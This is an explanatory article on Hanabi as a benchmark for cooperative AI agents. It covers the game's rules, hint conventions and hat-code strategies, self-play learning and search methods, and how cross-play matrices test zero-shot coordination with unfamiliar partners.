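# Cooperative Card Games and Coordination Benchmarks for AI Agents: How They Work and What They Measure

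## What is a cooperative game with hidden information, and why test AI agents with one?

In a cooperative game with hidden information, all the players share one score, and each lacks information that the others hold. Because the score is shared, nobody gains by deceiving the others. The game is difficult because players must act well on partial knowledge while working out what the others know and how they will interpret each move. Artificial intelligence researchers use such games to test agents, which are programs that choose actions based on what they observe. The best-studied example is Hanabi, a card game for two to five players that the French designer Antoine Bauza published in 2010. It won the Spiel des Jahres, the leading prize for board games, in 2013. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a standard test for AI.

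Hanabi's shared score separates it from most of the games in which computers became famous. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sorts situations with several agents by their rewards. In competitive settings, such as chess and two-player poker, one side's gain is the other's loss. In mixed settings, each agent has its own reward, and their interests partly clash. In fully cooperative settings, such as Hanabi, all agents share a single reward.

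### The rules of Hanabi

The deck has 50 cards in five colours (red, green, blue, yellow and white). Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, starting with the 1 and ending with the 5. Each player holds five cards in a game of two or three players and four cards in a larger game. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so everyone sees every hand except their own.

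On each turn a player must give a hint, discard a card or play a card.

To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank to one teammate and must correctly point out every matching card in that teammate's hand. In the version that Bard and colleagues use, the hint cannot name a colour or rank that is absent from the hand. The team starts with eight information tokens and uses one for each hint. When none are left, the player must discard or play a card.

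A player who discards puts a card face up on the discard pile, draws a replacement and recovers one token for the team. Players cannot discard while the team has all eight tokens.

A player may play a card without knowing what it is. If it is the next card in its colour, it joins that colour's stack. If not, it goes to the discard pile and the team loses one of its three lives. Either way, the player draws a new card. Completing a stack with its 5 returns a token, unless the team already has eight.

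The game ends when the team finishes all five stacks, when it loses its third life, or when every player has taken one final turn after someone draws the last card. The score is the number of cards on the stacks, up to 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses all three lives scores zero. Bard and colleagues follow this rule, whereas much earlier research on Hanabi counted the cards the team had played before it failed. The two methods can give very different scores to a team whose members misread each other's hints, because misread hints lead to lost lives.

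In one position from the same paper, four players, here called Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev, take turns in that order. The yellow stack has reached 2, the white stack is at 1, and the red and blue stacks are empty. Ann sees that Ben holds a red 1, which the team can play now, and a yellow 1, which it no longer needs. If she points out his 1s, he won't know which to play, so she spends a token to tell him which of his cards is red.

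Ben now knows that this card is red and that his other cards are not. This is grounded information, meaning information that an action reveals regardless of what the players have agreed. He does not know the card's rank, but he can infer that it is probably playable, because Ann used a token on it when Cara was holding a blue 1 that also deserved a hint. He plays it, which starts the red stack, and draws a new card. Suppose Cara, who has heard nothing about her own hand, then discards. She draws a replacement, and the team gets Ann's token back. When Dev's turn comes, the team has one more point and as many tokens as before Ann's hint.

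Teams need inferences like Ben's because hints are scarce. To identify a card fully, its holder needs two facts, its colour and its rank, and 25 cards have to reach the stacks. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. Of the 50 cards, 25 are surplus. When the deck runs out, two players still hold ten cards between them, and at most two of those (one for each player's last turn) can be cards the team still needs. The other eight are surplus cards that were never discarded, which leaves 17 discards that each return a usable token. With the eight starting tokens and four from completed stacks (the fifth stack ends the game), the total is 29. The maximum is lower with more players. One hint can cover several cards, but not enough for hints alone to fully identify all 25.

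### Policies, training and the formal model

A policy is the complete rule an agent uses to choose its action from what it has seen so far. A Hanabi policy covers every possible situation, including how the agent responds to each possible hint. Researchers usually describe the problem of finding good policies for a team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Decentralised" means that each agent acts on its own observations, "partially observable" means that no agent sees everything, and "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the agents' actions. Amato's *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the parts of the model, which fit Hanabi as follows.

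| Part | Meaning | In Hanabi |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | the decision-makers | the two to five players |
| States | the full truth about the situation, with probabilities for the starting state | all hands, the order of the deck, stacks, discards, tokens and lives; the shuffle sets the start |
| Actions | what each agent can do | hint, discard, play; off turn, only "wait" |
| Transition function | the probability of each next state, given the state and everyone's actions | the rules for moving cards, tokens and lives |
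| Reward function | one number for the whole team at each step | points gained or lost |
| Observations | what each agent can perceive | the other hands and everything on the table |
| Observation function | the probability of each observation | the rule that hides a player's own cards |
| Horizon and discount factor | the number of steps, and the weight of later rewards against earlier ones | the length of the game; normally no discount |

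A solution to a Dec-POMDP is a joint policy, which consists of one policy for each agent. Each policy maps that agent's own history of actions and observations to its next action. The best joint policy has the highest expected total reward. The number of joint policies grows very fast with the number of steps. Suppose two agents each have two possible actions and two possible observations per step. Over three steps, an agent can face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different observation histories, so it has 2⁷ = 128 policies that involve no chance, and the pair has 128² = 16,384 joint policies. A fourth step raises the count to over a billion. In the worst case, solving a Dec-POMDP exactly takes exponential time even if P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

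Researchers therefore rarely look for the exact optimum in a game of Hanabi's size. Many use reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to raise its expected score. Chance affects many parts of this process, including the neural network's initial settings, the shuffles, and the moves the agent tries. A seed is the number that fixes these random choices. Two training runs that differ only in their seeds apply the same method independently.

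An agent needs teammates during training. The simplest approach is self-play, in which the agent trains with copies of itself or with partners that train alongside it. Researchers can also test an agent in self-play by having it play with those same partners. Either way, each player's partner has learned exactly the habits that the player relies on.

### Why such games differ from chess and two-player poker

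Self-play works very well in competitive games for a mathematical reason. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, equilibrium strategies are interchangeable, meaning that each player can take their strategy from any equilibrium and the result is still an equilibrium with the same payoffs.

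*Zero Sum Games* (Rubinstein, 2005) uses the payoff that each equilibrium strategy guarantees to show that all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same value. Suppose player 1 receives v in the equilibrium (x, y) and v′ in the equilibrium (x′, y′). Player 2 cannot gain by leaving y, and player 2's gains are player 1's losses, so x guarantees player 1 at least v against any strategy. By the same reasoning, y′ holds player 1 to at most v′. If player 1 plays x and player 2 plays y′, player 1 receives at least v and at most v′, so v cannot exceed v′. Pairing x′ with y shows that v′ cannot exceed v. The two values are therefore equal, and the pairs (x, y′) and (x′, y) also yield that value.

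A poker program that has found an equilibrium by playing against itself can therefore play a stranger without its expected result falling below the value of the game. This holds whatever the stranger does, even if the stranger learned a different equilibrium or none at all.

A shared score removes this protection. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes a minimal example in which two players each choose A or B, and both receive 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. The choices could be driving on the left or the right side of the road. Both driving on the left is an equilibrium with the best possible score, and so is both driving on the right. But if a driver who keeps left meets one who keeps right, both score 0, even though each strategy is optimal with a partner who makes the same choice.

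The philosopher David Lewis based his account of social conventions in *Convention* (1969) on cases like these, including driving, which he called coordination problems. In a coordination problem, the players' interests largely coincide and there are at least two stable solutions, so each player must choose based on what they expect the others to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarizes a convention, in Lewis's analysis, as an arbitrary and self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. It is self-perpetuating because nobody has reason to depart from it while the others follow it, and arbitrary because a different regularity would have worked. Lewis also required common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the conditions hold, knows that the others know it, and so on. That requirement is demanding for a trained network, and several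 philosophers think it is too demanding even for people. A weaker definition is enough for studying game-playing agents, under which a convention is a shared way of acting or interpreting actions that works because the partner follows it too, though another would have worked as well.

*Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Hanabi. Under one policy, a hint about green also tells the receiver that their rightmost card is playable, while another policy uses a hint about yellow for this. The policies are equally good, and a team can score well with either, but partners who use different ones misread each other's hints.

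Some of Lewis's critics hold that conventions can be more or less arbitrary, and Hanabi seems to support them. According to Bard and colleagues, even beginners start hinting at playable cards in their first game, and their teammates confidently play cards they can only partly identify, but nobody would arrive at the green code that way.

How far a player should rely on a convention depends on how bad the result is if the partner doesn't follow it. In one of Lewis's examples, both players receive 3 if they both make the ambitious choice and 1 if they both make the cautious one. A player who is ambitious alone receives −26, and one who is cautious alone receives 0. If p is the probability that the partner will be ambitious, the ambitious choice has an expected value of 3p − 26(1 − p) and the cautious choice 1 − p, so ambition is better only when p is above 0.9. An elaborate code in Hanabi carries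 a similar risk, since it saves tokens with a partner who knows it but can lose lives with one who does not. In self-play p is close to 1, so training does not push agents to account for this risk.

Players who share a score can also get stuck in a bad equilibrium. If no player signals on purpose or looks for signals, no one can raise the score by changing strategy alone, because teammates would miss any hidden meaning in a hint, and a player who looked for hidden meanings would find none. Bard and colleagues point out that agents that learn by gradual improvement find such equilibria hard to leave.

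### Why researchers chose Hanabi

Many earlier experiments on communication between agents gave them a separate channel for messages that used no resources and had no other effect on the game, which economists call cheap talk. Hanabi has no such channel, so every signal is also a move. A hint uses up a token and a turn, and even a discard lets the others infer something about why the player chose it. Because hints are scarce, a team that uses only their literal content will do worse than it could, and agents have to learn to infer more from actions than the rules specify. Bard and colleagues hoped that this would push research towards agents that reason about the beliefs and intentions of others.

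Hanabi is also fast to simulate. The software the researchers released, the Hanabi Learning Environment, needs about 0.1 milliseconds per turn on an ordinary processor. Their longest training runs used 20 billion turns, which *A Cooperative Benchmark*, the announcement of the software, equates to about 166 million hours of human play at 30 seconds a move. One processor could simulate that many turns in just over three weeks, not counting the much larger amount of computation needed for learning. By default, the software also tracks what past hints have revealed about each card, so the test does not measure memory. It removes the cues that people pick up at a real table, such as a partner's eye movements or a long pause before a move.

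Bard and colleagues set two challenges. In the self-play challenge, one learning process controls every player, and the aim is the highest average team score. The players are like friends who have agreed on their signals beforehand. Researchers can enter with training limited to 100 million turns, which favors agents that learn quickly, or with unlimited training. They report the average score over at least 1,000 games.

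In the ad hoc challenge, the agent joins teammates it has never met, drawn from a pool that should contain varied styles of play. Bard and colleagues recommend letting it first watch ten games that the teammates play among themselves. It then takes one seat for a single game, after which the testers wipe its memory and start again. A policy that scores well only when its partners follow it exactly is of little use here, because the agent has to recognise its teammates' conventions from only ten games and adapt to them.

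## How can a team score almost perfectly without being able to play with anyone else?

A Hanabi team gets at most 29 hints for the 25 cards it wants to play, so it needs to get a lot of information from each one. A hint also shows which cards don't match, and Walton-Rivers, Williams and colleagues (2017) point out in *Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents* that this negative information can add up over a few turns until a player knows what a card is.

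But the hint that reveals the most is often the wrong one to give. In an example from Bard and colleagues, a player could tell one teammate that four of their cards are blue, or tell another that a single card is a 1. The first hint reveals more, but early in the game the second is more useful because that teammate can play the card immediately.

Strong teams attach extra meaning to the choice of hint. Teammates can recover this meaning by working out why the player chose that hint, or by applying a code the team agreed on before the game.

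### Inferring meaning from intent

When Ann told Ben which of his cards was red, he inferred that he could play it. Her choice of colour also suggests that he holds another 1, which the team can't use. If the red card were his only 1, she could have pointed it out by rank just as well.

Experienced players go further with a move called the finesse, which Bard and colleagues illustrate in the same position. Cara holds a red 2, which she cannot play yet because the red stack is empty. Ann tells her that this card is a 2. The white stack needs a 2, and both green 2s are in the discard pile, so Cara will probably assume hers is the white 2 and try to play it.

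Ben's turn comes before Cara's. He can see that her card is the red 2 and that she is about to play it by mistake. Ann can see this too, so her hint makes sense only if Ben holds the red 1 and can prevent the mistake by playing it first. He plays his newest card, which is the red 1, and Cara then plays her red 2. Ann has used one token to get two cards played, without giving Ben a hint.

Bard and colleagues argue that players could work out a finesse without agreeing on it beforehand. But Ben still needs to know which of his cards to play, and playing the newest one is a small convention. If he doesn't understand, the team loses a life and Cara's card, one of its two red 2s.

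*Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination* (2022) treats the finesse as a departure from a team's usual policy that teammates can understand from the departure itself. The researchers searched 1,000 games for positions that allowed a finesse, forced the first two players to carry it out, and checked whether the third would play the card. They also built a planning method, IMPROVISED, that looks for finesses during a game. When an agent sees a teammate take an action that is very unlikely under the usual policy, it treats the action as the start of a finesse and carries out its own part. IMPROVISED noticeably raised the average score above that of the usual policy alone.

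### A code from hat puzzles

A code can convey more with each hint, but only to players who have learned it. *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* (Cox, De Silva and colleagues, 2015) takes its code from a puzzle in which five people each wear a red or blue hat, see every hat but their own, and guess their own colours aloud in turn. The first person can say "blue" if the other four are wearing an odd number of blue hats, and "red" if the number is even. Each of those four can then work out their own colour by counting the blue hats on the other three. Those four are certain to guess correctly, and the first person has a 50% chance.

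In five-player Hanabi, each player holds four cards and can play or discard any of them, so there are eight possible recommendations for a hand. There are also eight kinds of hint, because a player can name either a rank or a colour to any of four teammates. Cox and colleagues number both sets from 0 to 7.

| Number | Recommendation for a hand | Hint that announces the number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | play card 1 | rank hint to the next player |
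| 1 | play card 2 | rank hint to the second player along |
| 2 | play card 3 | rank hint to the third player along |
| 3 | play card 4 | rank hint to the fourth player along |
| 4 | discard card 1 | colour hint to the next player |
| 5 | discard card 2 | colour hint to the second player along |
| 6 | discard card 3 | colour hint to the third player along |
| 7 | discard card 4 | colour hint to the fourth player along |

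A fixed list of priorities determines the recommendation for each hand. The first priority is to play a playable 5, and the next is to play the playable card with the lowest rank. If no card is playable, the recommendation is to discard a card that the team no longer needs or can best spare. Anyone who can see a hand can therefore work out its number.

Suppose Ann is about to give a hint in a five-player game, with Eli sitting after Dev. She sees that the right recommendations are 3 for Ben, 0 for Cara, 6 for Dev and 2 for Eli. They sum to 11, which is 3 modulo 8 (the remainder when 11 is divided by 8). To announce 3, she gives a rank hint to the fourth player after her, Eli, and can name any rank in his hand.

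Each teammate sees three of the four hands that Ann added up. They subtract those hands' three numbers from 3, then add 8 as needed until the result is between 0 and 7.

| Player | Sum of the other three numbers | 3 minus that sum | Own number (modulo 8) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0 + 6 + 2 = 8 | −5 | 3 | play card 4 |
| Cara | 3 + 6 + 2 = 11 | −8 | 0 | play card 1 |
| Dev | 3 + 0 + 2 = 5 | −2 | 6 | discard card 3 |
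| Eli | 3 + 0 + 6 = 9 | −6 | 2 | play card 3 |

Ann has used one token to give four players a recommendation each. They can't always follow all four, because every card played changes the stacks. If two players hold a red 2, both may receive a recommendation to play it, and the second to do so would lose a life. Players therefore follow a recommendation to play only if nobody has played a card since the hint, or if one player has and the team has made fewer than two errors. Here Ben and Cara play their cards, and Dev gives a new hint if the team has a token left.

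In a million simulated games, this strategy averaged 23.00 points and reached 25 in 16% of games. Cox and colleagues think people could use it after a little practice. They also designed a stronger version in which the number narrows down the identity of one card in each hand. Two such hints always identify a card fully, unless the team no longer needs it. This version averaged 24.68 points and reached 25 in 76% of games, but it requires too much bookkeeping for people to use.

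Jeff Wu, a programmer, extended the idea in his program WTFWThat, which plays with two to five players. *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* (2018) explains that Wu found more ways to tell hints apart. With hands of four cards, a player can always give a teammate a colour hint that includes the leftmost card, a rank hint that includes it, or a hint that leaves it out. With four players, this gives at least nine distinct messages instead of six, and often twelve. The program uses these messages to show which cards are playable and, when enough messages are available, what those cards are.

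A newcomer would mislead such a team with sensible hints. Suppose someone who doesn't know Cox and colleagues' code takes Ann's seat in the example above, sees that Ben can play his fourth card, and tells him its rank. Under the code, a rank hint to the next player stands for 0, so all four teammates work out the wrong number. Ben gets 0 and plays his first card instead of his fourth. Cara has a playable card but gets 5, a recommendation to discard a different one. Dev has nothing playable but gets 3, a recommendation to play his fourth card. Eli gets 7, a recommendation to discard.

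### The self-play record in 2019

Bard and colleagues compared hand-written programs with learning agents in self-play. The table gives average scores, with the share of perfect games in brackets.

| Program | Type | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | hand-written; tracks what everyone knows about each card | 22.99 (29.6%) | 23.12 (13.8%) | 22.19 (2.1%) | 20.25 (0.004%) |
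| FireFlower | hand-written; human-style conventions and search | 22.56 (52.6%) | 21.05 (40.2%) | 21.78 (26.5%) | – |
| HatBot | hand-written; the recommendation code | – | – | – | 22.56 (14.7%) |
| WTFWThat | hand-written; Wu's extended code | 19.45 (0.3%) | 24.20 (49.1%) | 24.83 (87.2%) | 24.89 (91.5%) |
| Rainbow | learned; 100 million turns | 20.64 (2.5%) | 18.71 (0.2%) | 18.00 (0%) | 15.26 (0%) |
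| Actor-Critic-Hanabi-Agent (ACHA) | learned; 20 billion turns | 22.73 (15.1%) | 20.24 (1.1%) | 21.57 (2.4%) | 16.80 (0%) |
| Bayesian Action Decoder | learned; two players only | 23.92 (58.6%) | – | – | – |

With three or more players, every hand-written program beat both Rainbow and ACHA. WTFWThat does better as the team grows because each hint informs more players at once. With two players there is only one receiver, so the sum has a single term and the trick gives no advantage.

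Cox and colleagues simulated a team whose players cheat by looking at their own cards and then follow simple rules. The team averaged 24.87 points, and the researchers wondered whether a legal strategy could do better. WTFWThat did, averaging 24.89 with five players. This was possible because the cheating team did not make perfect use of what it knew. No strategy can score 25 every time, because some shuffles make it impossible, such as one with all fifteen 1s at the bottom of the deck.

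### Learning a code through self-play

The learning agents had to discover their signals by trial and error. This is difficult because an agent has to try unusual moves to improve, and random moves make its signals less reliable.

Suppose a certain hint is the right move in only one of every 100 situations, and the partner knows what it means. A two-player turn offers up to 20 moves. If the sender picks one of 20 moves at random a tenth of the time and plays the right move otherwise, it will give this hint in 90.5% of the situations that call for it and in 0.5% of the others. Because the others are 99 times as common, a partner who sees the hint can be only about 65% sure that the situation calls for it. That is too uncertain to risk a life, so the partner learns to ignore the hint, and the sender has no reason to keep using it.

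Bayesian Action Decoder (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018, *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*) avoids this by making the random choices public. The method uses a public belief, a set of probabilities for the hidden cards based only on what all players know. Every agent can compute this belief, and the learned policy uses it to choose a list of moves for the player whose turn it is, with one move for each set of cards that player might be seeing. The player makes the move listed for the cards they see. The others know the whole list, so they can rule out every set of cards for which it gives a different move.

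If the sheet lists a red hint exactly when the partner's newest card is playable, a red hint proves that the card is playable, and any other move proves that it isn't. The method explores by trying different sheets at random, but all agents use the same random seed, so they can always identify the sheet in use. A two-player game has about 6.2 × 10¹³ possible pairs of starting hands, too many to track exactly, so the method keeps approximate probabilities for each card.

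The agent learned a convention much like the red hint in this example. When it hinted at red or yellow, the partner played its newest card next in more than 80% of cases. All the best agents that Foerster and colleagues examined used two colours in this way. By the researchers' measure, the agents were about 40% less uncertain about the hidden cards than they would have been with only grounded information and card counting.

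*Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019) presented a simpler solution. During training, an agent using the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) selects two actions on each turn. It carries out one, which may be random, and its teammates see the other, which it currently considers best, as an extra input. This lets them learn what the agent's deliberate choices mean while it still explores. After training, the agent stops making random moves, so the two actions are always the same and the teammates no longer need the extra input.

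Hu and Foerster first tested this in a tiny game in which a pair can score 8 without communicating and 10 by signalling through their moves. Adding the extra input raised a standard learning method's average score from about 9.5 to 9.97. In Hanabi, their best SAD agents scored 24.08 with two players, 23.93 with three, 23.81 with four and 23.01 with five. They had also trained the two-player agent to predict hidden features of the game. With three players, a simpler comparison method scored slightly higher, at 23.99.

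SAD was still well behind WTFWThat in the larger games. Hu and Foerster suggest this may be partly because SAD does not deliberately explore different conventions. A hat code is especially hard to find in small steps, because a player who starts announcing sums gains nothing until the others start subtracting.

### Improving a code by search

Learning produces a policy before the game starts, and search improves it during play by examining the current position. *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes one such search method, SPARTA. SPARTA starts from a blueprint, a policy that all players have agreed to follow.

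In the simplest version, only one player searches. That player lists the hands they might hold, rules out those that don't fit the blueprint players' actions so far, and weights the rest by probability. For each possible move, the player simulates many ways the game could continue if everyone followed the blueprint from then on, then makes the move with the best average result. Lerer and colleagues proved that this cannot lower the expected score, apart from an error that shrinks as the number of simulations grows.

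If several players search, each must know what the others' searches would have recommended, or they will misread one another's moves. The players therefore repeat each teammate's search, with the same random seed, for every hand the teammate might have seen. There can be nearly 10 million such hands at the start of a two-player game, so players follow the blueprint instead of searching when the number is too large. If they set the limit at 10,000 hands and postpone some calculations until new hints have narrowed the possibilities, they can still search on 86% of turns.

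Fickinger, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, compared methods in the two-player game. Their blueprint policy averaged 24.23 points. Search by one player raised the average to 24.57, and search by both raised it to 24.61. Their method, which briefly retrains the policy for the current position, reached 24.62.

The newest learned agent is Ataraxos, which Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues describe in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025). They designed it for the board game Stratego, where it beat the most successful human player, and then adapted it to Hanabi. One network learns to play through self-play, and a second learns to guess the hidden cards. Before each move, the agent samples likely hands from the second network, simulates its possible moves, and adjusts its policy for that one decision. The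 table compares its results with those that *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) lists for WTFWThat with SPARTA added. Perfect games are in brackets.

| Players | Ataraxos | WTFWThat with SPARTA |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.654 (77.5%) | – |
| 3 | 24.863 (89.9%) | 24.83 |
| 4 | 24.852 (88.4%) | 24.96 |
| 5 | 24.410 (58.1%) | 24.94 |

Sokota and colleagues compare Ataraxos only with other learned agents, and it outscores them at every team size. It scores slightly higher than the hat code with three players but lower with four and five. With five players, WTFWThat scores higher than Ataraxos even without search.

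### What a self-play score measures

Bard and colleagues recommend that researchers report the mean and standard deviation over at least 1,000 games, a histogram of scores, the share of perfect games and the training curve for every seed. Rainbow falls under their rules for limited training, and the other two learning agents fall under those for unlimited training.

The two-player results for SmartBot and FireFlower show why the average score is not enough to compare teams. FireFlower, whose creator designed it to win outright, plays perfect games almost twice as often as SmartBot. Which of them has the higher average depends on how researchers count bomb-outs, the games a team loses by using up its three lives. SmartBot leads by 22.99 to 22.56 if bomb-outs count as zero, but FireFlower leads by 23.37 to 23.09 if they keep their points, as in the results of Foerster and colleagues. Bayesian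 Action Decoder averages 24.174 if bomb-outs keep their points and 23.917 if they count as zero. A bomb-out leaves at most 24 cards on the stacks, so at least 1% of its games must have ended that way to produce this difference.

The training curves matter because published scores usually come from the best run. SAD's best five-player agent scored 23.01, but the average over 13 runs was 22.06. Bard and colleagues trained 50 two-player ACHA agents independently, and about a third stayed below 15 points and seemed to have stopped improving. Bard and colleagues also advise playing more test games as scores get closer. Over 1,000 games, the standard error of Ataraxos's two-player average would be about 0.02, and its lead over the previous record is only about 0.03.

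Even with complete reporting, a self-play score measures how well a team finds and uses a joint code. It doesn't measure whether a stranger could understand that code. Bard and colleagues found ACHA agents that had similar scores but used different signals. One used colour hints to show that its partner could probably discard their fourth card, while another used different colours to show which card its partner should play.

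Even players who share a blueprint can be mismatched. Lerer and colleagues found that SPARTA did poorly when several players searched independently, each assuming that the others were still following the blueprint. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that SAD agents also do poorly with partners unlike themselves.

SmartBot interprets its teammates' moves on the assumption that they all use its own policy. When they don't, it can conclude that one of its cards has no possible identity. Bard and colleagues paired it with ACHA agents, and SmartBot crashed in every game because ACHA made moves that SmartBot assumed no player would make. After some simple fixes the games ran to the end, but the teams scored zero.

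## How does a test tell a private convention from an ability to play with strangers?

Cross-play tests whether a team's score depends on a private code by giving its members new partners. The score should fall if the agents' signals rely on a code that arose in one training run, but stay about the same if they rely on grounded information or on inferences that any sensible partner would make.

### The cross-play matrix

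Researchers train several agents separately, usually by running the same program with different seeds. Each agent then plays many games with every other agent and with a copy of itself. The average scores go in a square table called the cross-play matrix, with a row for the agent that moves first and a column for the agent that moves second. The diagonal shows the self-play scores, and the other cells show scores with partners from other runs.

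*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formulas for summarising the matrix. Let S be the number of agents and J(i, j) the average score when agent i moves first and agent j second.

- Average self-play = the sum of J(i, i) over all S agents, divided by S
- Average cross-play = the sum of J(i, j) over all cells where i and j differ, divided by S(S − 1)
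- Self-play–cross-play gap = average self-play − average cross-play

Here is an invented example with three Hanabi agents.

| Moves first | A second | B second | C second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 22 | 4 |
| B | 20 | 23 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 22 |

Average self-play is (24 + 23 + 22) / 3 = 23. Average cross-play is (22 + 4 + 20 + 3 + 2 + 3) / 6 = 9, so the gap is 14 points. Agents A and B seem to have learned similar signals, because they average 21 together, while C averages 3 with either of them. No pair scores near the average of 9. Wolski and colleagues found that real cross-play scores also tend to cluster around several values, so a test with only a few seeds can miss a cluster.

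*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses the matrix to sort agents into groups. It measures the similarity of each pair by dividing the sum of their cross-play scores by the sum of their self-play scores: (J(i, j) + J(j, i)) / (J(i, i) + J(j, j)). In the invented example, this gives 42/47 = 0.89 for A and B but 6/46 = 0.13 for A and C. If two agents score zero in both self-play and cross-play, the formula is undefined, and the method sets their similarity to 1 because both have failed in the same way.

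A small gap can also mean that the agents are equally bad with everyone. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained some Hanabi agents with a partner that moved at random. These agents averaged 1.04 points in self-play and 1.06 in cross-play, so they had almost no gap but could hardly play. The cross-play average matters more than the gap, which mainly helps explain a low average.

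One bad agent can also distort the average cross-play score. In a matrix of 12 agents, each agent appears in 22 of the 132 cells off the diagonal. Hu and colleagues tested 12 SAD agents that had also learned to predict whether their cards were playable. Their average cross-play score was 17.65, but it rose to 21.09 without the worst agent, so that agent averaged only about half a point with the other 11.

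The 132 cells share agents, so they are not 132 independent measurements. Wolski and colleagues therefore calculate margins of error using each training run in only one pairing with another run of the same program.

### The lever game and zero-shot coordination

Training for a high self-play score can lead an agent away from the choice that works best with strangers. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating. They receive a lever's payoff only if they both pull it.

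Suppose every lever gives a reward of 1. Nothing distinguishes the levers, so the players can only choose at random. They match one time in ten, for an average reward of 0.1.

Suppose one lever gives a reward of 0.9 and the other nine still give 1. Players who choose at random among the nine match one time in nine, so their average reward is about 0.11. If both pull the odd lever, they receive 0.9 every time. The odd lever would be the better choice at any reward above 1/9.

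Self-play does not lead to this solution, because two agents that train together can settle on one of the nine levers and score 1. Hu and colleagues trained self-play agents with 30 seeds, and the agents learned to earn the full point with their own partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs. If each run settles on one of the nine levers at random, the cross-play matrix has 1 in every diagonal cell and an average of about 0.11 elsewhere. Agents that pull the odd lever score 0.9 in every cell, so their self-play score is lower but equals their cross-play score.

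The nine levers are symmetric, meaning that swapping any two would not change the rules or the payoffs. Hanabi's five colours are symmetric in the same way, so a code that uses green hints would work just as well with yellow ones.

People often solve such problems with shared cues. In an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, two friends who lose each other in New York might both head for the same landmark. Hu and colleagues exclude such cues by assuming that the levers have no labels both players would recognise.

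Hu and colleagues call the general problem zero-shot coordination and compare it to self-driving cars from different manufacturers meeting in traffic. Several developers agree on a training method, and each uses it to train an agent without consulting the others. The agents then meet for the first time and cannot adapt to each other. The problem is to find the method that the developers should have agreed on. The method Hu and colleagues propose, Other-Play, leads both agents to the odd lever.

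In a full test, several developers would each write their own version of the method. That is expensive, so researchers usually run one program with different seeds, which is called inter-seed cross-play.

Ad hoc teamwork is a broader problem. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) describes it as cooperating with unfamiliar teammates of many types, without a strategy developed in advance. The teammates need not have used any agreed training method, and the agent can often learn about them by observation.

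Suppose a partner in the lever game always pulls the fourth lever, which pays 1. An agent that pulls the odd lever receives nothing. A test of zero-shot coordination would not count this against the agent, because the partner did not use the agreed method. A test of ad hoc teamwork would, if the agent had watched the partner pull the fourth lever in earlier games.

### The 2019 results in Hanabi

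Bard and colleagues tested ad hoc play with the ten best of their independently trained ACHA agents and their best Rainbow agent. Each pair played 1,000 games. Every agent scored 20 or more with a copy of itself. Scores fell sharply with other partners, and some agents scored almost zero with every other agent.

The researchers repeated the test with four players, seating one agent with three copies of another. The agents again did fairly well in self-play and very badly with other agents. Neither ACHA nor Rainbow could use sample games to adjust to a partner, so the results depended only on whether the agents' signals happened to match.

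Bard and colleagues included only one Rainbow agent because different Rainbow runs had learned nearly the same strategy. They suggest two reasons. Rainbow remembers only the last action, which rules out most complicated codes. Its agents also lose nearly all their early games, so the runs may in effect start learning from the same point.

Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2020) measured how well Rainbow agents from separate training runs play together in *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners*. Their five agents averaged slightly higher in cross-play (18.80) than in self-play (18.55), so by this measure they had no private convention.

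Canaan and colleagues then paired the same agents with the seven simple rule-based programs that Walton-Rivers and colleagues had used. Two of these score close to zero with almost anyone, because one moves at random and the other plays recklessly by design. With the other five, the Rainbow agents averaged between 5.2 and 6.5 points, while the five programs averaged 14.6 with copies of themselves. The Rainbow agents could play with one another because they had all learned the same habits, which the rule-based programs did not share.

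### Testing with a pool of unfamiliar partners

Bard and colleagues proposed an ad hoc challenge in which an agent watches ten of its partner's games, then plays one game with that partner. The challenge can detect this kind of failure because the partners need not come from the agent's own training method. They may be hand-written or learned, and the testers keep them separate from those used in training.

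The test should run at least 1,000 trials for each partner in the pool, with the agent in a random seat each time. These trials should include at least 100 different sets of sample games, so that the result does not depend on a few especially revealing games.

Bard and colleagues also considered giving the agent ten practice games with the partner, or averaging its scores over the first ten games with no preparation. They preferred sample games because these show how the partner plays when its team is coordinating properly. This focuses the test on whether the agent can recognise the intent behind the partner's moves.

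In a game for three to five players, the agent being tested takes one seat and copies of a single partner fill the rest. Several different partners might misunderstand one another, and the agent would then score poorly even if it played well.

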